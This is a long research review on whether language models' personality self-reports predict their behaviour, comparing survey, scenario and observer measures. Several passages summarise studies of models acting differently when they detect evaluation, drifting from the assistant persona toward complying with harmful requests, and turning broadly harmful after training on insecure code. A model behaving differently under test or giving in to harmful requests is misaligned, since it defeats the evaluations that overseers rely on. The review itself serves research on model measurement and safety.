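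| Task and question | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour in both arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence (attitude) | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game (intention) | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Sycophancy is the clearest example of how a questionnaire can change the behaviour that follows it. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar in the two arrangements (.59), but their behaviour was not. Qwen 235B's behaviour in one arrangement correlated at −.96 with its behaviour in the other, so the settings under which it gave way most after the questionnaire were those under which it gave way least without it. The good agreement in the shared conversation did not reflect a lasting tendency to resist or yield.

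For honesty, most of the agreement between stated attitude and behaviour remained when they were measured in separate conversations. Something common to both conversations, either in the model or in the settings, must therefore have influenced both the attitude and the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues regard this as their clearest case but call it provisional, because the design of the honesty questions prevented them from running one of their checks. The reversal for implicit bias also remained when the conversations were separate.

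Of the eleven models, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) kept a clearly positive average across tasks in separate conversations. Qwen 235B, whose average had been almost as high as Haiku's in a shared conversation, fell from .72 to −.14.

The researchers then tested whether a character description would give the models a more stable identity to report. They used thirty descriptions that varied in occupation, background and personality. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But no model that had lost cross-method agreement regained it, and for honesty the correlation fell from .53 to .38.

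Matching the breadth of the question to the act therefore does help, but much of the gain came from showing the model the answer. The correlations are also within single models rather than across models.

### Scenarios that match the questionnaire

Researchers can also leave the questions broad and change the behavioural measure to fit them. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses short decision scenarios, each aimed at a narrow part of one Big Five trait, such as trust or organisation. The respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to give somebody, and then explains it in about fifty words. An LLM judge converts the number and the explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5. On a sample of 200 responses, 98.5 per cent of the judge's scores were within one point of the median human rating.

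The team first tested the scenarios on people. Over three rounds, it revised or replaced those that did not correlate with participants' questionnaire answers and kept eleven, with correlations ranging from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness. If a model's answers and decisions disagree on these scenarios, the reason cannot simply be that the two never agree in people. However, this selection probably inflated the human correlations, because with samples of 47 or 94 people some scenarios will have passed by chance. The comparison also assumes that a decision that reveals trust in a person reveals it in a model.

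Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch as the average squared difference between questionnaire and decision scores across the five traits. It was .445 for people. Among the Qwen3 models, it rose from .234 at 8 billion parameters to .849 at 32 billion and 1.541 at 235 billion. These models may also differ in their training and in how they reason before answering, so size may not be the cause.

The squared difference between two scores is small whenever both are close to neutral, which is why the smallest Qwen3 model scored .189, better than people. It is large whenever one method gives higher scores overall, even if the two methods rank the models identically. In GLM-5, the two scores for neuroticism were 2.31 points apart, which alone adds about 1.07 to the model's total, more than twice the value for people on all five traits. The gap therefore helps show whether to take a score literally,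 but it doesn't estimate convergence.

One change to the prompt reduced the gap in 12 of the 13 models for which the researchers could compare results. Before deciding, the model had to state its personality traits, say which of them the situation involved and work out how to act consistently with them. This makes the decision match the description more closely, but it doesn't make the description more accurate about what the model does without those instructions.

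Taubenfeld and colleagues matched the two methods item by item. They turned the 155 statements they had kept into claims about advice. For instance, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that people should do so. An LLM wrote sixteen scenarios for each statement, each with one course of action that followed the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked every scenario, which left 2,262. Each of 25 models was then told to commit to one course of action and responded to every scenario twenty times in its own words.

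This design addresses both content and breadth, because the situations suit a chat assistant and each trait score is based on hundreds of them. Self-reports still predicted the advice poorly. Models generally described themselves as low in impulsiveness, for example, but often recommended the impulsive option, such as seizing an opportunity before checking the practical details.

A mismatch in the overall level of impulsiveness does not show that the models were ranked in the wrong order. In a summary on Google's website under the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) also report inconsistencies among models within each trait, though they say they did not aim to settle the debate about self-reports. Range restriction may have contributed to these inconsistencies. When the researchers took one response from each of ten models, on average at least 83 per cent of the responses recommended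 the same action, even in scenarios that divided people evenly.

### Is the instrument or the model at fault?

The evidence for faults in content and response format is strong. Many items written for humans make no sense for a chat assistant, and unbalanced questionnaires mostly measure how readily a model agrees with statements. Measuring traits too broadly also lowers agreement between methods, as it does in people. The evidence against using human constructs is weaker, since Contreras's replacements did little better.

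No fix has yet produced good agreement between models' ordinary self-descriptions and their behaviour across situations. Asking specific questions improved agreement within a conversation and, for honesty, between conversations. Telling models to act consistently improved agreement by changing their behaviour. Items with content suited to language models did not distinguish one model from another, and matching scenarios to items did not make self-reports good predictors of behaviour. Balancing the items is still the most promising of the fixes that have not been tested directly against observer ratings or behaviour.

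Meyer and colleagues say in their abstract that the apparent profiles are not properties of the models, but they are more cautious in their discussion. When consistency falls to zero on a balanced instrument, there are two possible explanations. The items may be invalid for language models, so that a different instrument would detect a stable trait, or the models may have no such trait. All 29 instruments came from human psychology, and both explanations predict the same result on them. The response bias is fairly stable within each type of instrument, so a model has at least one lasting habit, though not the one the researcher wanted to measure.

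A different kind of instrument gives some reason to keep looking. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how masculine or feminine a word is. Each model rated the same words five times, which let the researchers separate four sources of variation: the models' shared rating of a word, a model's tendency to rate high or low, its distinctive response to that word, and noise.

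A model's particular views accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for its association with gender. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations. Models therefore differ in stable ways that response bias cannot explain, and an instrument can detect these differences if it is designed to separate them from response bias.

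However, rating a word differs from both self-report and what a chat assistant ordinarily does, and an unusual opinion of one word does not establish a trait. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict what models do. Meyer and colleagues raise the same difficulty for dispositions in general, because a language model's behaviour depends so strongly on its context. A better questionnaire can remove bias and nonsense from the answers, but if a model's caution changes between a survey and a conversation, a single score still won't describe it accurately.

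## Does each method bring out a different but real persona?

A model that describes itself as bold but handles awkward requests cautiously may be bold in one kind of setting and cautious in another, so its self-description need not be wrong. On the third reading, questionnaires and conversations bring out different personas, and each persona governs how the model behaves in settings like the one that brought it out. Low convergence would then reflect a real feature of models that a better questionnaire would not remove.

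### Conduct in settings that resemble a survey

Repeating a questionnaire cannot distinguish a method-specific persona from a simulated respondent, because both can give the same answers every time. They differ in whether the profile affects the model's behavior outside questionnaires.

Suppose a model describes itself as very guarded in questionnaires but answers most awkward requests in chat. A company uses it to sort incoming requests, and it enters a risk rating from 1 to 5 in a form before passing each one on. This task resembles a questionnaire because it has a fixed question, a numbered scale and no user to talk to. If the model has a guarded persona in survey-like settings, it should give high risk ratings in the form. If its questionnaire answers only portray a simulated respondent, they don't help predict these ratings. A habit of choosing high numbers would also produce high ratings,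 so half of the forms should use 1 for the highest risk.

### How two informants can disagree and both be right

Psychologists sometimes ask a person's acquaintances, called informants, to rate their personality. A colleague may describe a man as organised while his sister describes him as messy, and both may be accurate, because he has deadlines and a quiet desk at the office but not at home. *Beyond Self-Reports* cites human research in which agreeableness and conscientiousness depend more on context than the other Big Five traits.

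The American psychologist Walter Mischel made such differences central to his account of personality. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises him as arguing that behaviour depends mainly on the specific situation and not on stable traits. He and Yuichi Shoda later described personality as a system in which each situation activates certain thoughts and feelings, which lead to certain behaviour. The if–then patterns linking situations to behaviour stay constant, as in this invented example with caution scores from 1 to 5.

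| | If at work | If on the road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Ana's colleagues say she is more cautious than Ben, but people who have ridden with both say Ben is the more cautious driver. Anyone who knows both patterns can predict what Ana and Ben will do at work and when driving, whereas an average of the two groups' ratings predicts neither well.

The psychologist William Fleeson kept the idea of a trait but redefined it in his Whole Trait Theory as a distribution of states, where a state is how cautious or sociable somebody is at a given moment. An extravert has quiet hours, but her distribution centres on a higher level of sociability than other people's. Her goals, mood and the people around her determine where in the distribution she is at any moment, while her average stays fairly stable.

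Both accounts allow behaviour to vary with the setting, but informants can disagree about the order only if the setting affects people differently. Ana and Ben change places because they respond differently to the two settings.

### Trait, state and error

Latent State-Trait theory puts the same idea into a formula. It splits each score into a stable part, a part that belongs to the person in that situation, and noise:

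score = trait + state + error

The share of the variance that comes from the trait is then:

Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated this share for 1,667 Reddit users. They took three posts by each user, all from different communities, and had GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. GPT-4o worked from features of the text, which one program extracted using dictionaries and another using a language model. Across 26 characteristics, stable differences between users made up 26 per cent of the variance with the dictionary features and 28 per cent with the language-model features. The rest was variation within users, which Harry and colleagues describe as state.

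That figure includes error, which their calculation cannot separate from state, and the error may be large. Scores for the same characteristic from the two sets of features correlated at only .06 on average, although both sets described the same posts and so should have reflected the same trait and state. Harry and colleagues attribute the low value to differences in calibration, but differences in level and spread do not affect a correlation. They also note that the two methods gave similar overall profiles for a post, with an average correlation of .71 across the 26 characteristics. Much of that similarity could come from patterns common to nearly all posts, such as higher typical scores on some questionnaires than on others.

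These data are about people. In a separate test of three language models, Harry and colleagues varied the psychological profile of the user and found that the replies barely changed. If models generally responded this little to the user, context-dependent personas would be less likely. But the test supplied profiles for six types of user, and a model might react more to distress that emerges during a conversation than to a description of it.

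Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, refine the split in a way that matters more for models. They study simulated populations, in which a language model plays many people from written profiles, and they separate the response to a situation that everybody shares from the response that is specific to one person. The same distinction applies when the respondents are models and the situations are methods of measurement. If y_mk is the score of model m by method k, then:

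y_mk = a_m + b_k + c_mk + e_mk

Here a_m is the model's general level of the trait, b_k is an effect the method has on all models, c_mk is this model's particular response to this method, and e_mk is noise. The shared effect b_k does not change the order of the models, so it cannot lower a correlation between methods. If the particular responses vary equally under both methods and are unrelated to each other and to the general level, the correlation between noise-free scores is:

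r = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(c))

In Contreras's study, the correlations between self-reports and human ratings average about .15 after correction for noise. On these assumptions, a general trait would account for about 15 per cent of the lasting differences between models within a method, and each model's particular response to the method would account for the other 85 per cent. The third reading treats the 85 per cent as personas. But the method-specific term, c_mk, would also include the effects of a simulated respondent and any response bias that is stable within one kind of instrument. The formula can't separate these from personas.

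Evidence that models behave differently across settings supports the third reading only if some models change more than others or in different directions.

### The same personality prompt in four conversations

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) applies Whole Trait Theory directly to language models. One model, prompted to be high or low in one Big Five trait, talked to a second model without such a prompt. The two made small talk, argued over a refund, agreed on which artworks to save from a fire, or discussed something that had upset the second model. An LLM judge rated the personality shown in each conversation.

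The judge's ratings of the high and low versions differed most in the small talk and the artwork task, and less or only partially in the refund dispute and the emotional conversation. Han and colleagues conclude that models, much like people, adapt how they express a personality to the context. However, the judge's instructions named the context, so its ratings may reflect an expectation that somebody demanding a refund would be less friendly. Word counts varied little across the four settings, with the agreeable version scoring 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words and the disagreeable one 4.6 or 4.7.

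Even if the judge was right, this effect is weaker than the third reading requires. A difference between two personalities that shrinks in a negotiation still runs in the same direction. For method-specific personas to explain Contreras's results, the more cautious of two models in one setting would often have to be the less cautious in another, as with Ana and Ben. The personalities also came from prompts, as in the earlier persona experiments.

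Wang and colleagues go further, proposing a Distributed Personality Framework in which a model's personality changes with its input. They gave people and models the same questionnaires several times and in different wordings. The models' scores varied more between repetitions than people's did, and the models' answers depended heavily on the wording. In a role-playing experiment, the personality a model displayed also depended on its parameter settings.

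The framework and the third reading share the idea that context shapes personality, but the framework's evidence partly counts against method-specific personas. If a questionnaire regularly brings out one persona, a reworded version should bring out the same one. If the profile changed with every rewording, each wording would need its own persona, and personas that narrow would predict almost nothing. The models in Contreras's study, which kept the wording constant, were far steadier.

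### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a theory from Anthropic of why a language model might have personas. They start from the view that next-word training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional heroes and robots. They then claim that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users of a chat assistant are mainly dealing with this character. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and Shanahan.

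Much of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite comes from cases where training on a narrow task changes a model broadly. For example, researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious character would secretly write insecure code, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely in all contexts. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the same code did not have this effect, since a helpful character would also write it on request.

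Descriptions can change behavior too. In another cited experiment, researchers trained a model on descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of German answers. When the model was told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

On this theory, a single well-trained Assistant with settled traits would answer questionnaires and handle requests in character, so the methods should agree. In Marks and colleagues' examples, which fit this prediction, a change in one setting spreads to others. The theory therefore has to explain low convergence, and its treatment of personas as real causes of behaviour does not by itself support the third reading.

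One explanation is that the model has a single persona that judges itself poorly, as many people do. Marks and colleagues give examples of assistants that describe themselves wrongly. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" as if it had ancestors, and a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. They also warn that training an assistant to deny having emotions might produce a character that has emotions but hides them. Such an assistant would give misleading self-reports even though its persona stayed the same.

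The third reading is that the model does not always play the Assistant, or plays it differently in different contexts. This explanation requires evidence that context alone can move a model from one persona to another.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such movement inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a consultant, a ghost and a leviathan, and collected 1,200 replies per character. They kept the replies that fitted the role and averaged their activations to give each character a position in the model's internal space. They also averaged the activations from the model's ordinary replies to find their position.

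Lu and colleagues then calculated the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters at one end to professional, helpful ones at the other, and the default assistant lay almost at the professional end. To measure how far a model is from its default persona, they defined the Assistant Axis as the average position of the default assistant minus the average position of the characters.

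In the experiment most relevant to method-specific personas, an LLM played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the default when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI and self-awareness. This happened in all three models and with three different LLMs playing the user, none of which was trying to make the model misbehave.

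The wording of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore depends more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was earlier. If this is generally true, a measurement method could bring out its own characteristic persona within a single turn, because it sends every model the same kind of message.

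Position on the axis also affects conduct. In one experiment a model first answered an unrelated question in character and then received a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the model complied, with correlations of .39 to .52. To test for a causal effect, the researchers stopped activations from falling below a chosen level on the axis, using this rule:

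h_new = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction of the axis, h·v is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. The rule raises any position below τ to τ and otherwise leaves the activations unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful replies by almost 60 per cent on prompts that assign a dangerous character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

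The axis also influences self-descriptions. Lu and colleagues had two base models, without post-training, complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end made the models use more words such as "friendly" and "helpful". One internal direction can therefore affect both how a model describes a speaker's character and how it behaves, although these effects were found in different models.

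This is good evidence that context moves models between personas in ways that affect their conduct, but it doesn't show that measurement methods do the same. Lu and colleagues did not include a questionnaire among their conversations, and it is hard to guess where one would fall on the axis. A request for a single number is the kind of bounded task that kept models close to the default, but questions about a model's own nature moved them away. The axis also measures only how close a model is to its default. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model playing the demon complied with more harmful requests.

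All three models also drifted in the same kinds of conversation. This looks like a shared effect (b_k in the earlier notation), which leaves the order of the models unchanged. The study would support the third reading more directly if some models had become more cautious in a given setting while others had become less cautious.

### Statements and scenarios in the 25-model study

Contreras did find that the order changed between two kinds of question. Before the factor analysis produced the five final scales, he had written items for twelve provisional dimensions, such as hedging and refusal. Each dimension had five scenarios and twenty statements for the model to rate from 1 to 5. Each scenario described a user's request and offered four replies that differed in how strongly they showed the trait. The model picked the reply it would be most likely to give. The software shuffled the replies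 each time to prevent position bias.

Scores from the statements and the scenarios for the same dimension had an average correlation of −.067 across the 25 models. A model's score on the hedging statements, for instance, did not help predict whether it would choose the hedged reply. Contreras concludes that the two formats elicit different ways of responding. He suggests that questionnaires may bring out a "survey-taking" persona, in which case the low agreement he found between self-reports and human ratings would reflect a difference between formats rather than a general failure of self-description.

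He also cites one case from *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Mixtral gave itself 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire but scored 5 out of 5 when it responded to a described situation.

The weak agreement may instead come from poor measurement. Contreras started with twelve dimensions, but the models' answers did not follow them. Factor analysis spread the retained statements over five different scales, and the final Responsiveness scale took statements from eleven of the twelve dimensions. If the twenty statements on a dimension did not measure one trait, their average was unlikely to agree with any other measure. Five scenarios are also a small sample of situations, and averaging thirty runs does not make up for that.

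Another difficulty is that the two formats are very similar. In both, the model received one item in a fresh conversation and had to answer with a single number. If surveys bring out their own persona, the scenarios should have brought it out too. A scenario contains a user's request, though, so it could instead bring out the persona that handles requests. In that case, the scenario answers should match the observer-rated replies more closely than the statement answers do. Contreras used the statements for his later analyses, but he released the scenario answers, so other researchers can test this.

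Results from the two formats can agree when a model works from the same description in both, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of simulated users.

### Answers from a model that recognises a test

People often present themselves more favourably when they think somebody is assessing them. *Large Language Models Display Human-Like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in language models. According to Contreras's summary, models' scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they received more survey items. The shift appeared when a model could infer that it was being evaluated, and it was larger in more capable models.

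This looks like a persona that tests bring out, similar to a job applicant on best behaviour. Song and colleagues later found that models can tell from an item's wording which trait it measures, which is a possible cue for the persona. Because the shift depends on a model's capability, it could also change how the models rank and so reduce convergence. It is unlikely to explain much of the low agreement in Contreras's study, where models saw only one item per conversation.

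Whether the model has adopted a persona depends on whether its behaviour also changes outside the questionnaire, just as an applicant on best behaviour is polite to the receptionist as well as the interviewer. The result, as Contreras describes it, concerns questionnaire answers, and a model that improved only those answers would fit the simulated-respondent reading just as well.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment showing that a model can behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, short notes on what kind of data a program expects, only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told that it was being evaluated or when the context suggested it. The difference between test and ordinary use therefore extended to the code the model wrote. But the researchers deliberately trained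 this difference into the model, and it remains to be shown that ordinary training produces such differences in traits like caution.

### Observers who know the subject from different settings

*Beyond Self-Reports* reproduces the human case of the colleague and the sister with models in every role. GPT-4o played 100 subjects with assigned personalities. It also played 15 observers for each subject (five friends, five relatives and five people from work). Each observer had five conversations with the subject in situations that suited their relationship, such as a discussion between colleagues, and then rated the subject on a 50-item questionnaire.

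Observers from work gave slightly higher ratings for conscientiousness than friends and relatives did. Relatives gave higher ratings for agreeableness than observers from work did. In people, these two traits depend the most on context. Ratings of the other three traits did not differ significantly between relationships.

The subjects may really have been more conscientious at work, as the third reading predicts, or the observers may have expected a colleague to be conscientious and rated the same conduct more generously. The study cannot separate these explanations because each observer rated only their own conversations. It would help to swap the transcripts, so that an observer in the role of a relative rated the work conversations.

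The differences are also in average level, and a shift that applies to all 100 subjects is again a shared effect. The subjects' ranking seems to have stayed largely the same. Ratings pooled across observers from all three relationships correlated with the subjects' self-reports at about .85 to .90 on every trait except openness, where the correlation was about .65. If the ranking had changed from one relationship to another, pooling would have obscured it. Part of the agreement with self-reports comes from the personality prompt, which was used for both the self-reports and the conversations.

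### A persona for every disagreement

A critic can object that no result could count against the third reading. If self-reports differ from observers' ratings, its proponents can infer a survey persona and a conversation persona. If statements and scenarios give different results, they can infer two survey personas, and if a reworded statement gets a different answer, they can add another for the rewording. The formula for y_mk has the same weakness because it contains a separate c_mk for every combination of model and method, so it can reproduce any table of scores exactly.

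A milder version of the objection applies to the persona selection model. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Hardly any human character would behave like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and failed, because it associated the character both with answering "no" to such questions and with being knowledgeable. That may be right, but a theory that can attribute strange behaviour to a badly played character can accommodate almost any behaviour. They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour is evidence for their theory.

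The claim becomes testable if several methods have to share one persona. A researcher would first sort methods into kinds of setting, before seeing any results, and then write each score as:

y_mk = a_m + b_k + p_mg + u_mk + e_mk

Here g is the kind of setting that method k belongs to, p_mg is the persona of model m in settings of that kind, and u_mk is whatever remains specific to the single method. The other terms are as before. With noise removed and the same variances throughout, the formula predicts two correlations:

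r_same kind = (Var(a) + Var(p)) / (Var(a) + Var(p) + Var(u))

r_different kinds = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(p) + Var(u))

Suppose the general trait accounts for 15 per cent of the variance, personas for 60 per cent and single methods for 25 per cent. Two methods of the same kind should then correlate at .75 and two methods of different kinds at .15. If personas account for none of the variance, the two correlations should be equal.

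The methods within a kind must measure conduct as well as self-description, because a simulated respondent or a shared response bias can also make two questionnaires agree. Measures like the risk ratings in the company's form would tell these apart, as long as the scale runs in both directions. The persona must also last beyond one conversation, but the agreement between words and conduct in Kocielnik and colleagues' study mostly did not. Some apparent personas may therefore just be a model staying consistent with text from earlier in the conversation.

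Sorting settings into kinds is the hardest part, because a researcher who can redraw the groups after seeing the results can make any theory fit. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* offers a possible starting point that does not rely on questionnaires. It uses 345,667 published records of AI agents at work, from 80 models on 21 benchmarks. With that many tasks, a researcher could group them by content alone and then check whether the models' ranking changes more between groups than within them. The comparison would have to keep versions of a model separate, because behavioural profiles also changed between model generations.

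## What evidence would separate the three readings?

All three readings predict a low correlation between self-reports and behaviour, so more such correlations cannot distinguish between them. Researchers need measurements for which the readings predict different results. Writing out the components of a score helps identify those measurements.

### What a low correlation leaves open

Suppose that researchers have standardised the scores from each method, so that across models they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score of model m by method k is then a weighted sum of four parts:

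z_mk = λ_k T_m + π_k P_mk + β_k B_mk + ε_k E_mk

Here T is the shared trait, which is the same across methods, P is the persona that the method brings out, B is response bias and E is noise. Each part also has a variance of 1, and the Greek letters are the parts' weights, called loadings. If the parts are independent, the squared loadings add up to 1, so a loading of .30 on the trait means the trait accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in the score.

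The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product across models. Multiplying out two such sums gives sixteen terms. If the parts are independent, within each method and between methods, every term averages to zero except the one that contains T twice. The variance of T is 1, which leaves:

r_12 = λ_1 λ_2

The correlation reveals only the product of the two loadings. The average of .09 that Contreras found between self-reports and human ratings could arise in at least three ways:

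| Case | Self-report's loading on the trait | Observers' loading on the trait | True correlation | Main content of the self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor questionnaire | .15 | .60 | .09 | response bias |
| Two strong personas with a weak common core | .30 | .30 | .09 | a survey persona |
| Simulated respondent | 0 | .60 | 0 | an invented character |

In the last case, the .09 would be due to chance. When the true correlation is zero, correlations from samples of 25 models have a standard deviation of about .20, and roughly a third of them are .09 or higher. Contreras's figure is an average over five scales, which varies less, but if the scales were unrelated to one another, about one sample in six would still give an average of .09 or higher.

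A third method does not help if it resembles one of the other two. Contreras's LLM judges correlated .13 on average with self-reports and .51 with human raters. With three correlations, a researcher can solve for the loadings:

λ_self = sqrt(.09 × .13 / .51) = .15

λ_human = sqrt(.09 × .51 / .13) = .59

This looks like the poor questionnaire in the table. But the humans and the judges read replies to the same messages, so any persona that conversation brings out affects both sets of ratings, and the calculation counts it as part of the trait. Suppose instead that all three methods load .30 on the trait, and that the human and judge ratings also load .65 on the same conversational persona. Those two sets of ratings would then correlate .09 + .42, or .51, with each other and .09 with self-reports. A sample of 25 models is too small to distinguish that .09 from the observed .13.

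### Five tests and what each reading predicts

The table lists five tests that go beyond a single correlation. A repaired questionnaire has balanced keying, content that suits a chat assistant, and questions as broad or narrow as the behaviour they are meant to predict.

| Test | Simulated respondent | Badly adapted instruments | Method-specific personas | Readings it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
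| Repair the questionnaire and compare it with observers | Agreement stays low | Agreement rises | Agreement stays low | Instruments from the other two |
| Use some balanced items to predict answers to fresh ones in the same format | Works only if the model always portrays the same respondent | Fails for items borrowed from people, works for suitable ones | Works | Instruments from personas, for borrowed items |
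| Record new conduct in settings that resemble the questionnaire | Self-report does not predict it | Only a repaired self-report predicts it | Self-report predicts it | Simulated respondent from personas |
| Measure self-report and behaviour in one conversation, then in separate ones | Agreement disappears in separate conversations | A repaired self-report works in both | Agreement survives only between settings of the same kind | Simulated respondent from the other two |
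| Change the trait in one kind of setting, then repeat every method | Conduct changes and self-descriptions do not follow | Conduct changes everywhere and repaired self-reports follow | Words and conduct change together, but only in that kind of setting | All three |

The inconsistency that Meyer and colleagues already found on balanced human questionnaires is a problem for the persona reading too, because a cautious survey persona should agree with statements about being careful and disagree with statements about being careless. Contreras's items were more consistent. On his scales, the average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements differed by at most 0.22 points after scoring, although Boldness and Verbosity kept few reverse-keyed statements. Verbosity would be a good scale to repair first, since its correlation with human ratings was already .40 and should rise in a balanced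 version if response bias is lowering it.

Separating the conversations has given mixed results so far. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the agreement on honesty mostly to "common-cause coupling", meaning something stable in the model, and the agreement on sycophancy to "context priming" by the model's own answers. Different traits may therefore need different readings.

The simulated-respondent reading would be weakened most if self-reports from fresh conversations predicted new conduct, or if they changed to match a trained change in behaviour that no training text had described. The instrument reading would be hard to defend if the two halves of a well-made questionnaire agreed with each other but predicted nothing that the models did, even where observers could see clear differences between the models. It would count against the method-specific persona reading if a stable questionnaire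 profile predicted conduct in survey-like settings no better than conduct in conversation.

### Why changing a trait tells more than comparing released models

Released models differ in caution, but also in developer, size and training data, and any of these other differences could create or hide a correlation. An experimenter can instead train a model to be more cautious and compare it with the original, which has the same developer and size and most of the same training. The experimenter also controls how large the change is, and so can make the models differ enough for a correlation to show.

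Such an experiment also gives information about the loadings that a correlation doesn't. If training raises the trait by Δ and leaves the other parts of the score unchanged, the average score by method k rises by λ_k Δ, so the ratio of the changes in two methods is λ_1/λ_2. The correlation between released models gives the product λ_1 λ_2, and the ratio and product together determine each loading.

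Suppose training raises caution by two standard deviations. With the poor questionnaire in the first table, the self-report score should rise by 0.30 and the observers' score by 1.20. With the two strong personas, both scores should rise by 0.60. With a simulated respondent, the self-report score should not change. The first two cases have the same correlation among released models.

The main weakness of this test is that it assumes training changes only the trait. Training could change how the model behaves in one kind of setting, or make the model more likely to agree with any statement. Researchers therefore have to repeat every method after training, with balanced items and in more than one setting.

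### Models that describe a habit they were trained into

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. The models could often describe the behaviour they had learned.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three settings of that study with open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. In one setting, the model learned to prefer risky options, such as a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. In another, it learned to write insecure code. The third was Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it first or revealing the aim.

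The questions afterwards were short and included whether the model preferred risk or safety, how secure its code was on a scale from 0 to 100, and which word it wanted the user to say. The table shows the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained habit. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed.

| What the researchers changed | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
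|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| One minimal adapter in one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| One optimised vector added to the activations | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

There is no untrained model to compare these figures with, but results from vectors trained for the other behaviour are a rough substitute. Vectors trained for risk produced the insecure-code answer in only about 20 per cent of cases, and vectors trained for code produced the risk answer in about 10 per cent.

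The experiment shows that a habit can show up in a model's self-description without any training on self-descriptions, which the simulated-respondent reading doesn't predict. A sceptic could reply that a model trained on risky options simply becomes more likely to produce the word "risk". That explanation fits the word game less well, because the model has to avoid saying the secret word, although the other player does say it.

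The last row suggests how the link could arise. When researchers add a vector to the activations, it acts on every text in the same way, so it can affect both which lottery the model chooses and how it answers a question about risk. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites related work in which this kind of self-knowledge sometimes remained even when training could only add a constant vector.

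Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and they suggest that models may adopt "self-aware personas" specific to a context. But risk-taking and careless programming are different habits, so it would be unsurprising for their vectors to differ even in a model with one persona. To support method-specific personas, a study would need to find that the same habit has a different direction under each method.

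### A change that the models reported, and one they did not

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) changed a much broader tendency. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code, and both kinds of training made the models more harmful on unrelated subjects. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code, which partly reversed the change.

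An LLM judge rated the models' harmfulness from their replies to 320 provocative prompts. The models also rated themselves in four formats. In one, they answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait, so a habit of choosing high numbers cannot explain their answers in that format. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three model sizes. The released models scored close to 0.

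| Training data | Harmfulness after harmful training | Harmfulness after corrective training | Self-assessment after harmful training | Self-assessment after corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | .71 | .43 | .62 | .14 |
| Code | .39 | .24 | .36 | .23 |

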